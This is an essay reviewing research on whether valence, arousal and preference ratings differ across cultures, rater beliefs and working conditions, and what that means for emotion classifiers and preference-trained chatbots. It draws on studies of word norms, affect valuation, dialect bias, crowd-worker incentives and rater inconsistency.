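Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared. Their arousal results had more recognizable differences: words about violence and illness stood out on the Polish side, and words about leisure and visual beauty on the English side. The conclusion about valence fits English and Polish well, but for Polish and French, valence matched no better than arousal. The French list had only about 1,000 words, compared with more than 13,000 for English, so the French directions are probably less exact. Some of the remaining differences, such as a cluster of Polish place names and another of Quebec surnames, came from the texts used to build the embeddings rather than from feelings.

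Norms can also correlate highly when individual raters disagree a lot. About 250 people rated each Finnish noun. Even if any two of them agreed so weakly that their ratings correlated at 0.1, the averages from two pools of that size would correlate at about 0.97. This follows from the averaging argument, and it means that averages can be reliable with 250 raters per item but are less so with three.

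### How models from different countries describe the same things

If rater pools had very different ideas of pleasantness, models from different companies and countries might differ in how positive they sound. In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) prompted 19 language models in Russian for opinions on 500 people, places, events, organizations and social groups connected with the former Soviet Union. The models came from Russia (such as YandexGPT and GigaChat), China, France and the United States. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for valence, arousal and dominance.

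The models' average valence stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, while their average arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58. When asked about the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia, YandexGPT gave a restrained answer about seismic safety and the lessons of the past, while Google's Gemma wrote of colossal catastrophe and unhealed wounds. Both answers were clearly negative, with valence scores of 0.20 and 0.05, but their arousal scores were 0.60 and 0.95. A model's arousal depended much more on how often it gave bland, generic answers than on whether it was Russian, and the Russian models did not form a separate group.

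Chetvergov and colleagues also had 15 people rate 300 of the answers, with three people per answer. These raters read whole answers, as preference raters do. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for valence, 0.28 for arousal and 0.21 for dominance. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rating, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would require averaging about eight ratings for valence and 23 for arousal. Agreement was again highest for valence, though 0.53 is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

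The narrow range among the models is weaker evidence. An average over 500 subjects can hide opposite opinions, because a model that praises one politician and condemns another can have the same average as a model that does the reverse. The automatic scores also tended to be too high for diplomatic language. For an answer about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, they averaged 0.90 for valence, while the human raters gave it 0.43 because they sensed ambivalence. The study did not examine who had supplied the models' training labels. The nineteen models could sound equally positive because their raters agreed, because the models learned from similar text, or because their developers all wanted a polite product.

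A model could plausibly learn from ordinary text which words are pleasant, which would leave raters less to decide. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal features that respond to emotion words in two models, one from Google and one from Meta. In both English and Chinese, valence and arousal were major dimensions organizing these features, and the features predicted how people rate words. But both models had already been further trained to follow instructions, so the results do not separate what the models learned from ordinary text from what they learned in that later training.

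### Pictures and videos

The evidence for shared valence is weaker when people react to something more complex than a word. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults*, showed 816 photographs from a standard research collection to 120 students at Zhejiang University in China and compared their ratings with those of 100 students in Florida. Valence differed significantly between the two countries for 259 pictures (32%) among women and 165 (20%) among men. These proportions are high given the very strict threshold the researchers set to allow for the hundreds of tests.

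Valence also differed on more pictures than arousal did, which is the reverse of the pattern for words. Arousal differed for 12% of the pictures among women and 16% among men. (These are counts of significant differences, not sizes, and arousal differences may be harder to detect if individuals vary more.)

Most disagreements were about how pleasant or unpleasant a picture was, and the two groups largely agreed on which pictures were good and which were bad. Huang and colleagues sorted the pictures into nine categories, such as animals, landscapes, violence and pollution, and counted how many in each had an average rating below the middle of the valence scale. The counts differed significantly only for women's ratings of erotic pictures. American women gave negative average ratings to 31 of the 100, and Chinese women to 67. Chinese women liked weddings and clothed couples best in this category,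 while American women gave their highest ratings to nudity. Men's counts for erotic pictures were almost the same (17 and 15).

The comparison has weaknesses. The American ratings date from 2001 and the Chinese ones from 2012, each group came from a single university, and the Chinese study excluded smokers, drinkers and people with a history of mental illness. Some of the gap may also come from how people use a rating scale. Chinese women gave lower scores than American women on 194 of the 259 pictures but higher scores on the other 65, so a general habit of marking low cannot be the whole explanation. Even if better sampling removed half of the differences, pools of American and Chinese women would still label many of these pictures differently, and hiring more of either group would not close the gap.

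Cowen and colleagues found something similar when they collected reactions to 2,185 videos in English, mostly from North America and Europe, and in Japanese. Valence ratings correlated at 0.74 between the two languages, after adjusting for noise within each. Arousal ratings did not correlate. Many specific emotions correlated much more strongly than valence, with amusement, fear, sadness and interest all above 0.9. The exact figures are uncertain because only 61 Japanese people took part and few participants rated valence. Still, the result counts against the idea that valence is the most basic and most widely shared judgment. Two people can agree that a video is frightening but disagree about whether being frightened is unpleasant. Their answers may depend on which feelings they want to have (their ideal affect).

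### A shared scale and a particular reply

Studies of smell show both agreement and difference across cultures in what people find pleasant. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) had 394 people rate 11 smells. The participants were Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Dani farmers in Papua, Pakistanis from around Lahore, and Scots. The four groups ranked the smells similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and all put fish last. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the Hadza gave fish 48.5, close to neutral, while the Pakistanis gave it 14. The Hadza used a simpler answer scale, which may account for part of this difference. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, which covered 909 people in 16 regions, also found that region mattered less for pleasantness than for intensity.

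Emotion labels record where a smell or a text falls on the scale, so a shared order is not enough. If one pool of raters scores a comment as neutral and another scores it as hostile, the comment gets two different labels, even if both pools agree that other comments are worse.

Preference labels seem less affected by some raters being harsher than others, because a rater only has to say which of two replies is better, and raters who rank replies in the same order will make the same choice. But agreement on an overall order comes mostly from items that are far apart in the ranking. Everyone prefers jasmine to fish, but jasmine ranked first for the Pakistanis and the Dani, third for the Hadza and fourth for the Scots.

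If two pools' average valence scores correlate at 0.93, as the Finnish and English norms do, and the scores follow a bell curve, the pools will put two randomly chosen items in the same order about 88% of the time. When one pool places the items a standard deviation apart, the other agrees with its order about 96% of the time. When it places them only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, agreement falls to about 67%, not far above chance. A contractor who ranked nine InstructGPT replies to one request had to order replies that were close together as well as the best and the worst.

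Preference raters also judge how a chatbot should respond in a given situation, which word norms don't measure. In the example of the failed exam, both groups of raters could give "sympathy" the same high score and "regulations" the same middling one, and agree that the first reply is warmer. They would still choose different replies, because only one group wants warmth from a chatbot in that situation.

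## The case that ratings carry the rater's culture and identity

Two raters can disagree about the exam replies even if both want some warmth. Suppose both give the warm reply 8 out of 10 for warmth and the cool reply 4. The first rater thinks a reply to someone who has failed an exam should be about a 7, while the second thinks it should be about a 5. If each picks the reply closer to their ideal, the first picks the warm reply and the second picks the cool one. In both cases, the chosen reply is 1 point from the rater's ideal and the other is 3 points away.

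People who think ratings carry culture and identity can therefore accept most of the evidence for a shared scale of valence. They claim that people from different backgrounds differ over which feelings are worth having, how much feeling suits a situation, and what feeling a text expresses.

### Which feelings people want to have

Affect valuation theory, which the psychologist Jeanne Tsai and two colleagues published in 2006, distinguishes the feelings people have (actual affect) from the feelings they would like to have (ideal affect). According to the theory, culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament does the reverse. Ideal affect influences what people choose and how they judge others.

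The theory's main predictions concern excitement and calm, which are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Tsai and her colleagues reasoned that American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, and that excitement helps people act. In their view, East Asian cultures put more weight on adjusting to others, and calm helps people notice what is going on around them. They therefore predicted that European Americans would value excitement more and East Asians would value calm more.

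To test this, the researchers wrote the Affect Valuation Index, a questionnaire that lists states such as "excited", "calm" and "dull". People rate how much they actually feel each state in a typical week and how much they would ideally like to feel it, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). In the 2006 research, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did, although the groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt. Chinese Americans valued excitement about as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either other group. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) report that people's goals to influence others or adjust to them helped explain the differences between groups.

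Those early comparisons relied on college students, who may not resemble other people in their countries. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled the answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2023. Cultural differences in ideal affect were again larger than differences in actual affect. This was true for students and for adults from the wider community, for published and unpublished data, and for data from Tsai's laboratory and from other teams. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians and East Asian Americans did.

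The evidence on calm is weaker. European Americans came to value calm more over the two decades, and some individual studies found no difference between them and East Asians, or a difference in the opposite direction from the original. Tsai and colleagues mention financial crises, political polarization and social media as possible reasons. Whatever the cause, raters from the same country might favor a calmer tone now than they would have 20 years ago. The pooled data also have gaps. The team asked for data from 103 reports and received none for 35, though eight of those reused data it already had.

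People's ideal affect also seems to influence their ratings of others. *Dynamics of ideal affect* (Tsai, 2013) reports that the more people value excitement, the friendlier they find people with excited rather than calm expressions, and the more highly they rate doctors who promote an energetic lifestyle. Those studies didn't include ratings of chatbots, but a rater who finds excited faces friendlier may well also find "That's amazing!" friendlier than "That sounds good."

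Cultures differ in how they view unpleasant feelings too. *Two Sides of Emotion* describes earlier research in which Asians were more likely than Euro-Americans to believe that negative emotions help with motivation and thinking, and less likely to try to improve their mood after a bad event. A rater with that belief might prefer a reply that lets a student be disappointed for a while over one that tries to cheer them up immediately.

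### Nations are not cultures

Labels such as "East Asian" and "American" group together people who may have quite different ideals. Tsai and colleagues found differences in ideal affect among East Asian groups. *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* found that Han Chinese reported more mixed feelings about a pleasant event than Mongolian Chinese did, although both groups live in China.

Broad contrasts between kinds of culture can also fail to predict which feelings people value. Psychologists often describe both Japan and Brazil as collectivist, meaning that people there put particular weight on their relationships and groups. But they have predicted that Brazilians would prefer excitement, because lively emotion helps people form relationships in Latin America. De Almeida and Uchida (2021), in *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, gave the Affect Valuation Index to 54 university students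 in each country. The Japanese students valued calm states more than excited ones, with averages of 3.8 for calm and 3.2 for excited. The Brazilian students' averages were 3.9 for calm and 3.7 for excited, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The countries also differed in actual affect. Japanese students felt calm more often than excited (3.1 and 2.4), while Brazilian students felt both about equally often (2.5 and 2.4). In this sample, culture did not clearly shape ideal affect more than actual affect. The sample of 108 students, all from leading universities, is too small and selective to overturn the pooled result, but the study is a good reason not to guess a rater's ideals from a general description of their country.

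### Habits of using a rating scale

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some groups tend to choose the middle of a scale and others the ends, so a gap between two countries' averages could come from these habits rather than from feelings. Tsai and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with the same person's other answers:

corrected score = (answer − the person's average answer) / the spread of the person's answers

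Suppose one person rates "excited" and "calm" 5 and "dull" and "sad" 1, while another person avoids extremes and rates them 4 and 2. Both people average 3, but their answers have standard deviations of 2 and 1. After the correction, both people's ratings become +1 for the pleasant states and −1 for the unpleasant ones.

The cultural difference in excitement is more convincing because it remains after the correction. But if the second person really wants milder feelings, the correction removes a true difference. The same problem affects datasets of emotion labels. A developer who rescales each rater's scores removes the effect of harsh and lenient raters, but also removes any real tendency of some raters to feel less strongly about everything.

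### What makes a pleasant feeling valued

Cultures could agree on which emotions are pleasant and still value them for different reasons. In *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) asked 244 students in Hong Kong and 253 in the Netherlands about emotions such as gratitude, pride, relief and awe. The students read a definition of each emotion and then answered six questions on nine-point scales. Three covered their own view of how positive and how aroused the emotion is, and how much it helps people get along with others ("socially engaging"). The other three covered how appropriate people in their society consider the emotion, how much they value it, and whether they approve of it.

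The researchers dropped schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, because both groups rated it as negative. To correct for rating habits, they subtracted each country's overall average from its answers and divided by the country's overall spread. The two countries then had almost the same average for positivity, 0.204 in Hong Kong and 0.195 in the Netherlands, but their ratings of individual emotions differed. Students in Hong Kong rated awe, hope, tenderness and being moved as more positive than Dutch students did. Dutch students gave higher ratings to amusement, inspiration, interest, surprise, relief and compassion.

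Sun and colleagues also estimated how closely each of a student's own ratings of an emotion's three properties was related to how much they thought their society valued that emotion. A coefficient of 0.25 means that an emotion rated one unit higher on one property is rated 0.25 units higher on perceived social value, with the other two properties held constant.

| Society's view | Country | Positivity | Arousal | Social engagement |
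|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued | Hong Kong | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Valued | Netherlands | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Approved of | Hong Kong | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Approved of | Netherlands | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Appropriate | Hong Kong | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Appropriate | Netherlands | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Positivity was the most important property for the Dutch students on all three questions. In Hong Kong, arousal and social engagement mattered more than positivity in whether people valued an emotion. So even a perfect measure of an emotion's pleasantness would predict its value better for the Dutch students than for people in Hong Kong.

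The arousal result fits poorly with affect valuation theory, which led Sun and colleagues to expect that arousal would matter more in the Netherlands. The result is not directly comparable with research using the Affect Valuation Index, because the students reported what their society values, whereas the index asks people what they themselves want. The comparison was also with the Netherlands, not the United States. Still, the evidence does not justify assuming that raters in Hong Kong prefer calm replies.

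### What people want from an AI

A person's ideal for their own feelings may differ from their ideal for a machine's. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues, including Tsai, asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants about AI directly. Each read about one imaginary future AI, such as a system that manages a home, helps people learn or monitors wildlife. They then rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings and emotions or one without.

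| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI with a personal connection to people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Chose an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The Chinese participants still considered control important, but they wanted much more connection. African Americans fell between the other two groups in how much they wanted connection and an AI with feelings, so these preferences vary within one country as well as between countries.

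If people chose chatbot replies in line with these wishes, the choice of rater pool would greatly change the model's behavior. Suppose 21% of one pool and 66% of another prefer a personal reply to an impersonal one. With the training settings from the exam example (two replies that start out equally likely, and β = 0.2), a model trained on the first pool's choices would give the personal reply about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 96% for a model trained on the second's.

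That calculation holds only if people's general wishes predict which particular replies they would prefer, and they may not. Ge and colleagues did not show participants any replies, and they say they don't know whether the stated preferences predict how people behave with real AI. The Chinese sample was also younger, richer and more male than the American ones. The differences in preferences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but with samples this small, other differences between the groups could still matter.

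People within each group also varied a lot. Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variance in how important participants rated control, 17% for connection, and 33% for a combined score from the nine choices. If the ratings of connection follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would rate connection as more important than a randomly chosen European American would about 79% of the time.

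### How much feeling people put into words

Raters may also judge a text against the amount of feeling they are used to reading. Cho, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, compared posts from 2,191 Twitter users in the United States and 2,191 users of Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. The two groups were similar in age and gender balance. The researchers scored each post by averaging the valence and arousal of its words, taken from a published list of about 20,000 English words and its Chinese translation.

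On both platforms, posts had higher arousal the further they were from neutral valence, and the increase was steeper on Twitter. For each unit of valence, arousal rose by 0.57 on Twitter and 0.40 on Weibo as posts became more negative, and by 0.18 and 0.09 as they became more positive. American users expressed strong negative feelings mainly through profanity, while high-arousal negative posts on Weibo were often about crime and the police. A reader used to one platform could plausibly find an ordinary post from the other flat or overwrought.

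The method has a serious weakness for this purpose, though, because its word list gives a Chinese word the same score as the English word it translates. The comparison therefore measures which words people use, but not how intense Chinese readers find them. Weibo also allowed longer posts, and averaging over more words tends to pull a post's score toward the middle. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that censorship affects Weibo and that neither platform's users represent their country. The finding fits the idea that Americans express more arousal, but part of the difference may come from the platforms.

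### The same event in six countries

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *CULEMO* by asking people in six countries how they would feel about the same 400 events. They kept emotion words out of the questions, translated the questions from English, and had native speakers check the translations. At least five raters in each country labeled every event as joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority label became the country's answer.

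| Event | US | Mexico | Germany | UAE | Ethiopia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You did not tip the waiter | Guilt | Guilt | Neutral | Neutral | Guilt | Guilt |
| Someone insults someone's religion | Neutral | Anger | Neutral | Anger | Anger | Neutral |
| Someone wears black to a wedding | Sadness | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Anger | Neutral |
| A person joins your meeting 10 minutes late | Anger | Anger | Anger | Neutral | Neutral | Anger |
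| You get into medical school | Joy | Joy | Neutral | Joy | Joy | Joy |

Germany and India agreed least and had the same label for only 29% of the events. The highest agreement was 55%, which the United Arab Emirates had with Ethiopia and also with Germany.

Even 55% can overstate agreement. German raters labeled 87% of the events neutral, and raters in the Emirates labeled 58% neutral. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both have chosen neutral for about 50% of the events (0.87 × 0.58). Cohen's kappa for Germany and the Emirates is therefore at most about 0.09, close to chance.

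These figures probably exaggerate how much raters would disagree about ordinary text, because Belay and colleagues looked for events that people in different cultures would feel differently about. Each panel also had only five raters, and two panels from the same country could agree well below 100% of the time on a question as personal as "How would you feel?" Without knowing that rate, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from culture. The researchers recruited most raters through Mechanical Turk but found some locally, including those for Amharic, the language of the Ethiopian questions, so the groups may have differed in more than nationality.

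In the examples above, raters from different countries mostly disagree about whether an event deserves any feeling at all, and no event is pleasant in one country and unpleasant in another. This is consistent with a shared rough ordering of events from bad to good. But a classifier trained on the German labels would label not tipping a waiter as neutral, while one trained on the American labels would predict guilt.

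### Hearing anger in another dialect

People who share a country and a language can also read the same words differently. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar. In "they be the real troublemakers," for example, "be" marks something habitual. White readers may also take "You're a fool" as an insult when it is meant as banter, as it often is among African Americans.

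The researchers started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet by how many features of the dialect it contained, then chose 875 tweets, about half with high scores and half with low ones. Twelve raters marked each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three of the raters were African Americans who spoke the dialect (the in-group), and nine did not speak it (the out-group).

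Dorn and colleagues compared the output of several emotion classifiers with reference labels. For tweets with low dialect scores, these labels came from all the raters who had seen the tweet. For tweets with high scores, they came only from in-group raters. Among tweets with no anger according to the reference labels, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of those with low dialect scores and 60% of those with high scores.

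SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers used a low threshold, counting an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. But other models showed a similar pattern with far fewer errors overall. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, falsely detected anger 2.8 times as often in high-dialect tweets and missed joy four times as often. A classifier based on GoEmotions, whose raters were all from India, falsely detected anger 2.3 times as often. The classifiers mostly agreed more with the out-group than with the in-group on joy, anger and disgust, but more with the in-group on love.

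In-group raters reported more of every emotion, including anger, except that the out-group saw more disgust in the high-dialect tweets. The two groups seem to have relied on different cues. Of the dialect features tested, the one most strongly related to the out-group's labels was a racial slur that speakers of the dialect often use without hostility (average coefficient 0.29, compared with 0.17 for the in-group). The in-group's labels were most strongly related to "done" as a marker of completed action, as in "she done left already". Swearing also affected the models' labels more than the in-group's, and a rater who treats swearing as a sign of hostility will misread many jokes.

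This is strong evidence that the classifiers and the in-group label the tweets differently, but the in-group is very small. Two people labeled 76% of the high-dialect tweets, and one person labeled the rest. Four of the twelve raters also co-wrote the study. Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because so few people cannot speak for a whole community. It helps that the in-group agreed well about anger, with an average kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the out-group. But different groups of raters produced the reference labels for the two halves of the sample, so part of the jump from 25% to 60% may come from the change of raters. Having a larger in-group label every tweet would show how much.

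The researchers also ran several classifiers on the full collection of tweets and compared the results with census data. Neighborhoods with a larger share of African American residents had higher rates of predicted anger, with a typical correlation of 0.27. Without human labels for those tweets, the correlation does not prove that the predictions were wrong. If they were wrong, the errors would affect these neighborhoods, for example when a city used such a classifier to measure the mood of its districts. These results do not establish whether reward models treat the dialect in the same way.

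### Beliefs as well as background

Raters with the same background can have different beliefs, and these beliefs can affect what they find offensive. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and political views rated the toxicity of social media posts and answered questions about their beliefs, including their views on race and free speech. Some posts contained anti-Black language, some were in African American English, and some were vulgar.

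More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Habits of using a rating scale cannot easily explain this pattern, because a generally strict rater would give both kinds of post higher scores. For the same reason, rescaling each person's scores to the same average would not remove the difference.

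The studies found associations, so they do not prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. But they suggest that a rater pool can match the census for race, age and gender and still lean toward one view of what is offensive, if people with certain beliefs are more likely to sign up or pass the screening. To detect such a lean, developers would need to ask raters about their beliefs as well as their backgrounds.

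## The case that ratings record the conditions of the work

A rater's background and beliefs change little from day to day, but the same rater may judge the same reply differently under different conditions. Someone who prefers the cool reply in the exam example might choose the warm one because the instructions recommend empathy, or because disagreeing with other raters could cost them money. On this view, a rating reflects pay, instructions, time pressure, screening and mood as well as the text. A developer who overlooks this can mistake the effects of working conditions for the raters' own preferences.

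### What the job rewards

Online platforms often pay raters by the piece. At 10 cents per comparison, a rater who spends a minute on each earns $6 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $18. Unless somebody checks the work, the slower rater earns nothing for the extra care. Raters therefore have a reason to rely on things they can see at a glance, such as a reply's length or a friendly opening.

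It is less clear whether speed makes labels worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 over the project. But the students worked about as fast on tweets where they all agreed as on tweets where they didn't. They were paid by the hour, so this doesn't test how people label when working faster earns them more.

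Clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk can also reject work and refuse to pay for it. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine of the platform's workers as they labeled tweets for hate speech against women. All nine used the platform mainly for the money, and most put the client's instructions ahead of their own opinion. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because some clients refuse to pay for it. Another followed clients' definitions of hate speech without always agreeing with them. But a worker with years of good standing felt free to use his own judgment, and he abandoned tasks that conflicted with his values. Nine interviews are too few to show how common each attitude is.

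In a separate study by the same team, 109 workers labeled tweets and filled in questionnaires. Those who most wanted their actions to match their principles agreed less often with the researchers' labels (correlation −0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching those labels required people to suppress their own values. These workers also marked more tweets as hateful, which is a simpler explanation for the disagreement. The researchers considered nearly two thirds of the tweets harmless, so anyone who flagged many tweets would often have disagreed with them.

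When pay depends on agreement, raters have a reason to guess what other people will say. Suppose a rater who prefers the cool exam reply earns a bonus for matching the majority of three other raters. If 65% of raters favor the warm reply, that majority will favor it 72% of the time, so the rater has a 72% chance of the bonus by choosing the warm reply and a 28% chance by answering honestly. If one in five of the votes for the cool reply changes for this reason, the warm reply's share rises from 65% to 72%, and the trained model gives it 99% of the time instead of 96% (with β = 0.2). Agreement between two randomly chosen raters also rises, from 54.5% to about 60%, which makes the dataset look more reliable even though it records what people like less accurately.

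Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which workers gave more consistent labels when asked to answer as they thought most others would. Buechel and Hahn's instruction to imagine the average reader probably had a similar effect on EmoBank.

Some developers pay for matching a set answer instead. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 preference raters and promised a bonus to those who correctly answered every "golden question", an item whose answer the researchers already knew. The researchers judged the quality of the raters' other work only on pairs for which a reward model gave one answer a probability above 90%. This is a reasonable way to catch careless raters, but it largely avoids pairs on which tastes differ. If a golden question is about tone, the "correct" answer is somebody's taste, and the bonus pays raters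 to match it.

### Answers from people who have no view

A forced choice produces an answer even from a rater who sees no difference between the replies. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters compared 120 pairs of replies and could call a tie. Among the five raters the researchers kept, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, many of these raters would have had to pick a winner they didn't believe in. One of Hettiachchi's interviewees, rating an aggressive tweet, wanted a third category for borderline cases, but the task offered only "hate speech" and "not hate speech", so he settled on "hate speech".

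The effect on training depends on how raters without a view choose. Suppose 80% of labels come from raters with a view, who prefer the warm reply four times out of five, and the other 20% from raters without one.

| How the indifferent raters choose | Share of labels for the warm reply | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| They may call a tie, and developers drop ties | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| They pick at random | 0.74 | 1.05 |
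| They pick the longer reply, which is the warm one | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| They pick the longer reply, which is the cool one | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Random picks only weaken the signal, but a shared shortcut pushes the reward toward a feature that these raters don't care about.

### Asking the same person again

Asking raters the same question twice can show whether they have a view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier judgments. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance.

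A repeat rate of 68% has more than one possible explanation. If people choose their usual favorite with probability 0.8 each time, they will match themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The rate would also be 68% if 36% of the answers were fixed and the rest were coin flips. In the first case nearly every label contains some information about taste, while in the second most contain none. A single retest cannot distinguish these cases. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch.

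Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested more directly how well raters understand their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and explained their decisions. On four trials each, the page asking for an explanation showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

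Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences while answering. The experiment is strong evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their original choices did not reflect real preferences. Raters saw only one reply, without its label, so they could notice the swap only by remembering unfamiliar text, and a person can forget which reply they chose even if they preferred it at the time. Some raters who reported nothing wrong still gave explanations that matched the reply they had actually chosen.

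### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, their answers were often weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they read that 10% die.

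Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to preference data. They argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four types along a scale from no information to a strong signal. To illustrate the types, they searched PRISM and found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart on the dataset's 100-point scale.

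| Type of answer | What produces it | Example and scores | Cases | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | A standard greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question |
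| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The proportions in this table describe only the inconsistent answers the researchers classified, not PRISM as a whole. Their classification depended partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They could not imagine one for greetings, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But PRISM's participants often scored several models' replies to the same opening message, and a plain greeting might deserve a higher score next to a rude reply than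 next to a charming one.

The broader figures for PRISM also need to be read with care. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to replies to nearly identical prompts, and report that 20% of the pairs differed by 15 points or more. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply better.

### How wording changes judgments of harm

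The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for requests with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be equivalent. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

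The averages for those two requests were 80 and 65. This gap matters more for training than one person's 100-point swing, because the difference is in the same direction across the group. Four other pairs differed in severity, for example in how graphic a story about animal cruelty the user wanted. In 7.9% of the ratings for these pairs, the apparently milder request scored more than 15 points higher. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, and some raters may have seen differences that the researcher didn't.

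For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five ratings, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's scores drawn at random

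A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most people's ratios were below 1. People with higher ratios tended to rate requests as less harmful (correlation −0.65), and those above the median ratio gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than those below it. Filtering out people with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

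The relationship is strong, but the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose two raters judge five requests in one theme, and the expected variance for both is 1,000. The first gives scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the requests range from mild to extreme, for a variance of 1,000 and a ratio of 1. The second gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, for a ratio of about 0.02. The first rater might give the same scores a month later, yet by this measure that rater is far less consistent than the second.

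The upper limit of the scale could also explain part of the correlation. A person who finds everything in a theme extremely harmful must score it all near 100, which produces a high average and little variance. More permissive raters have room to vary their scores.

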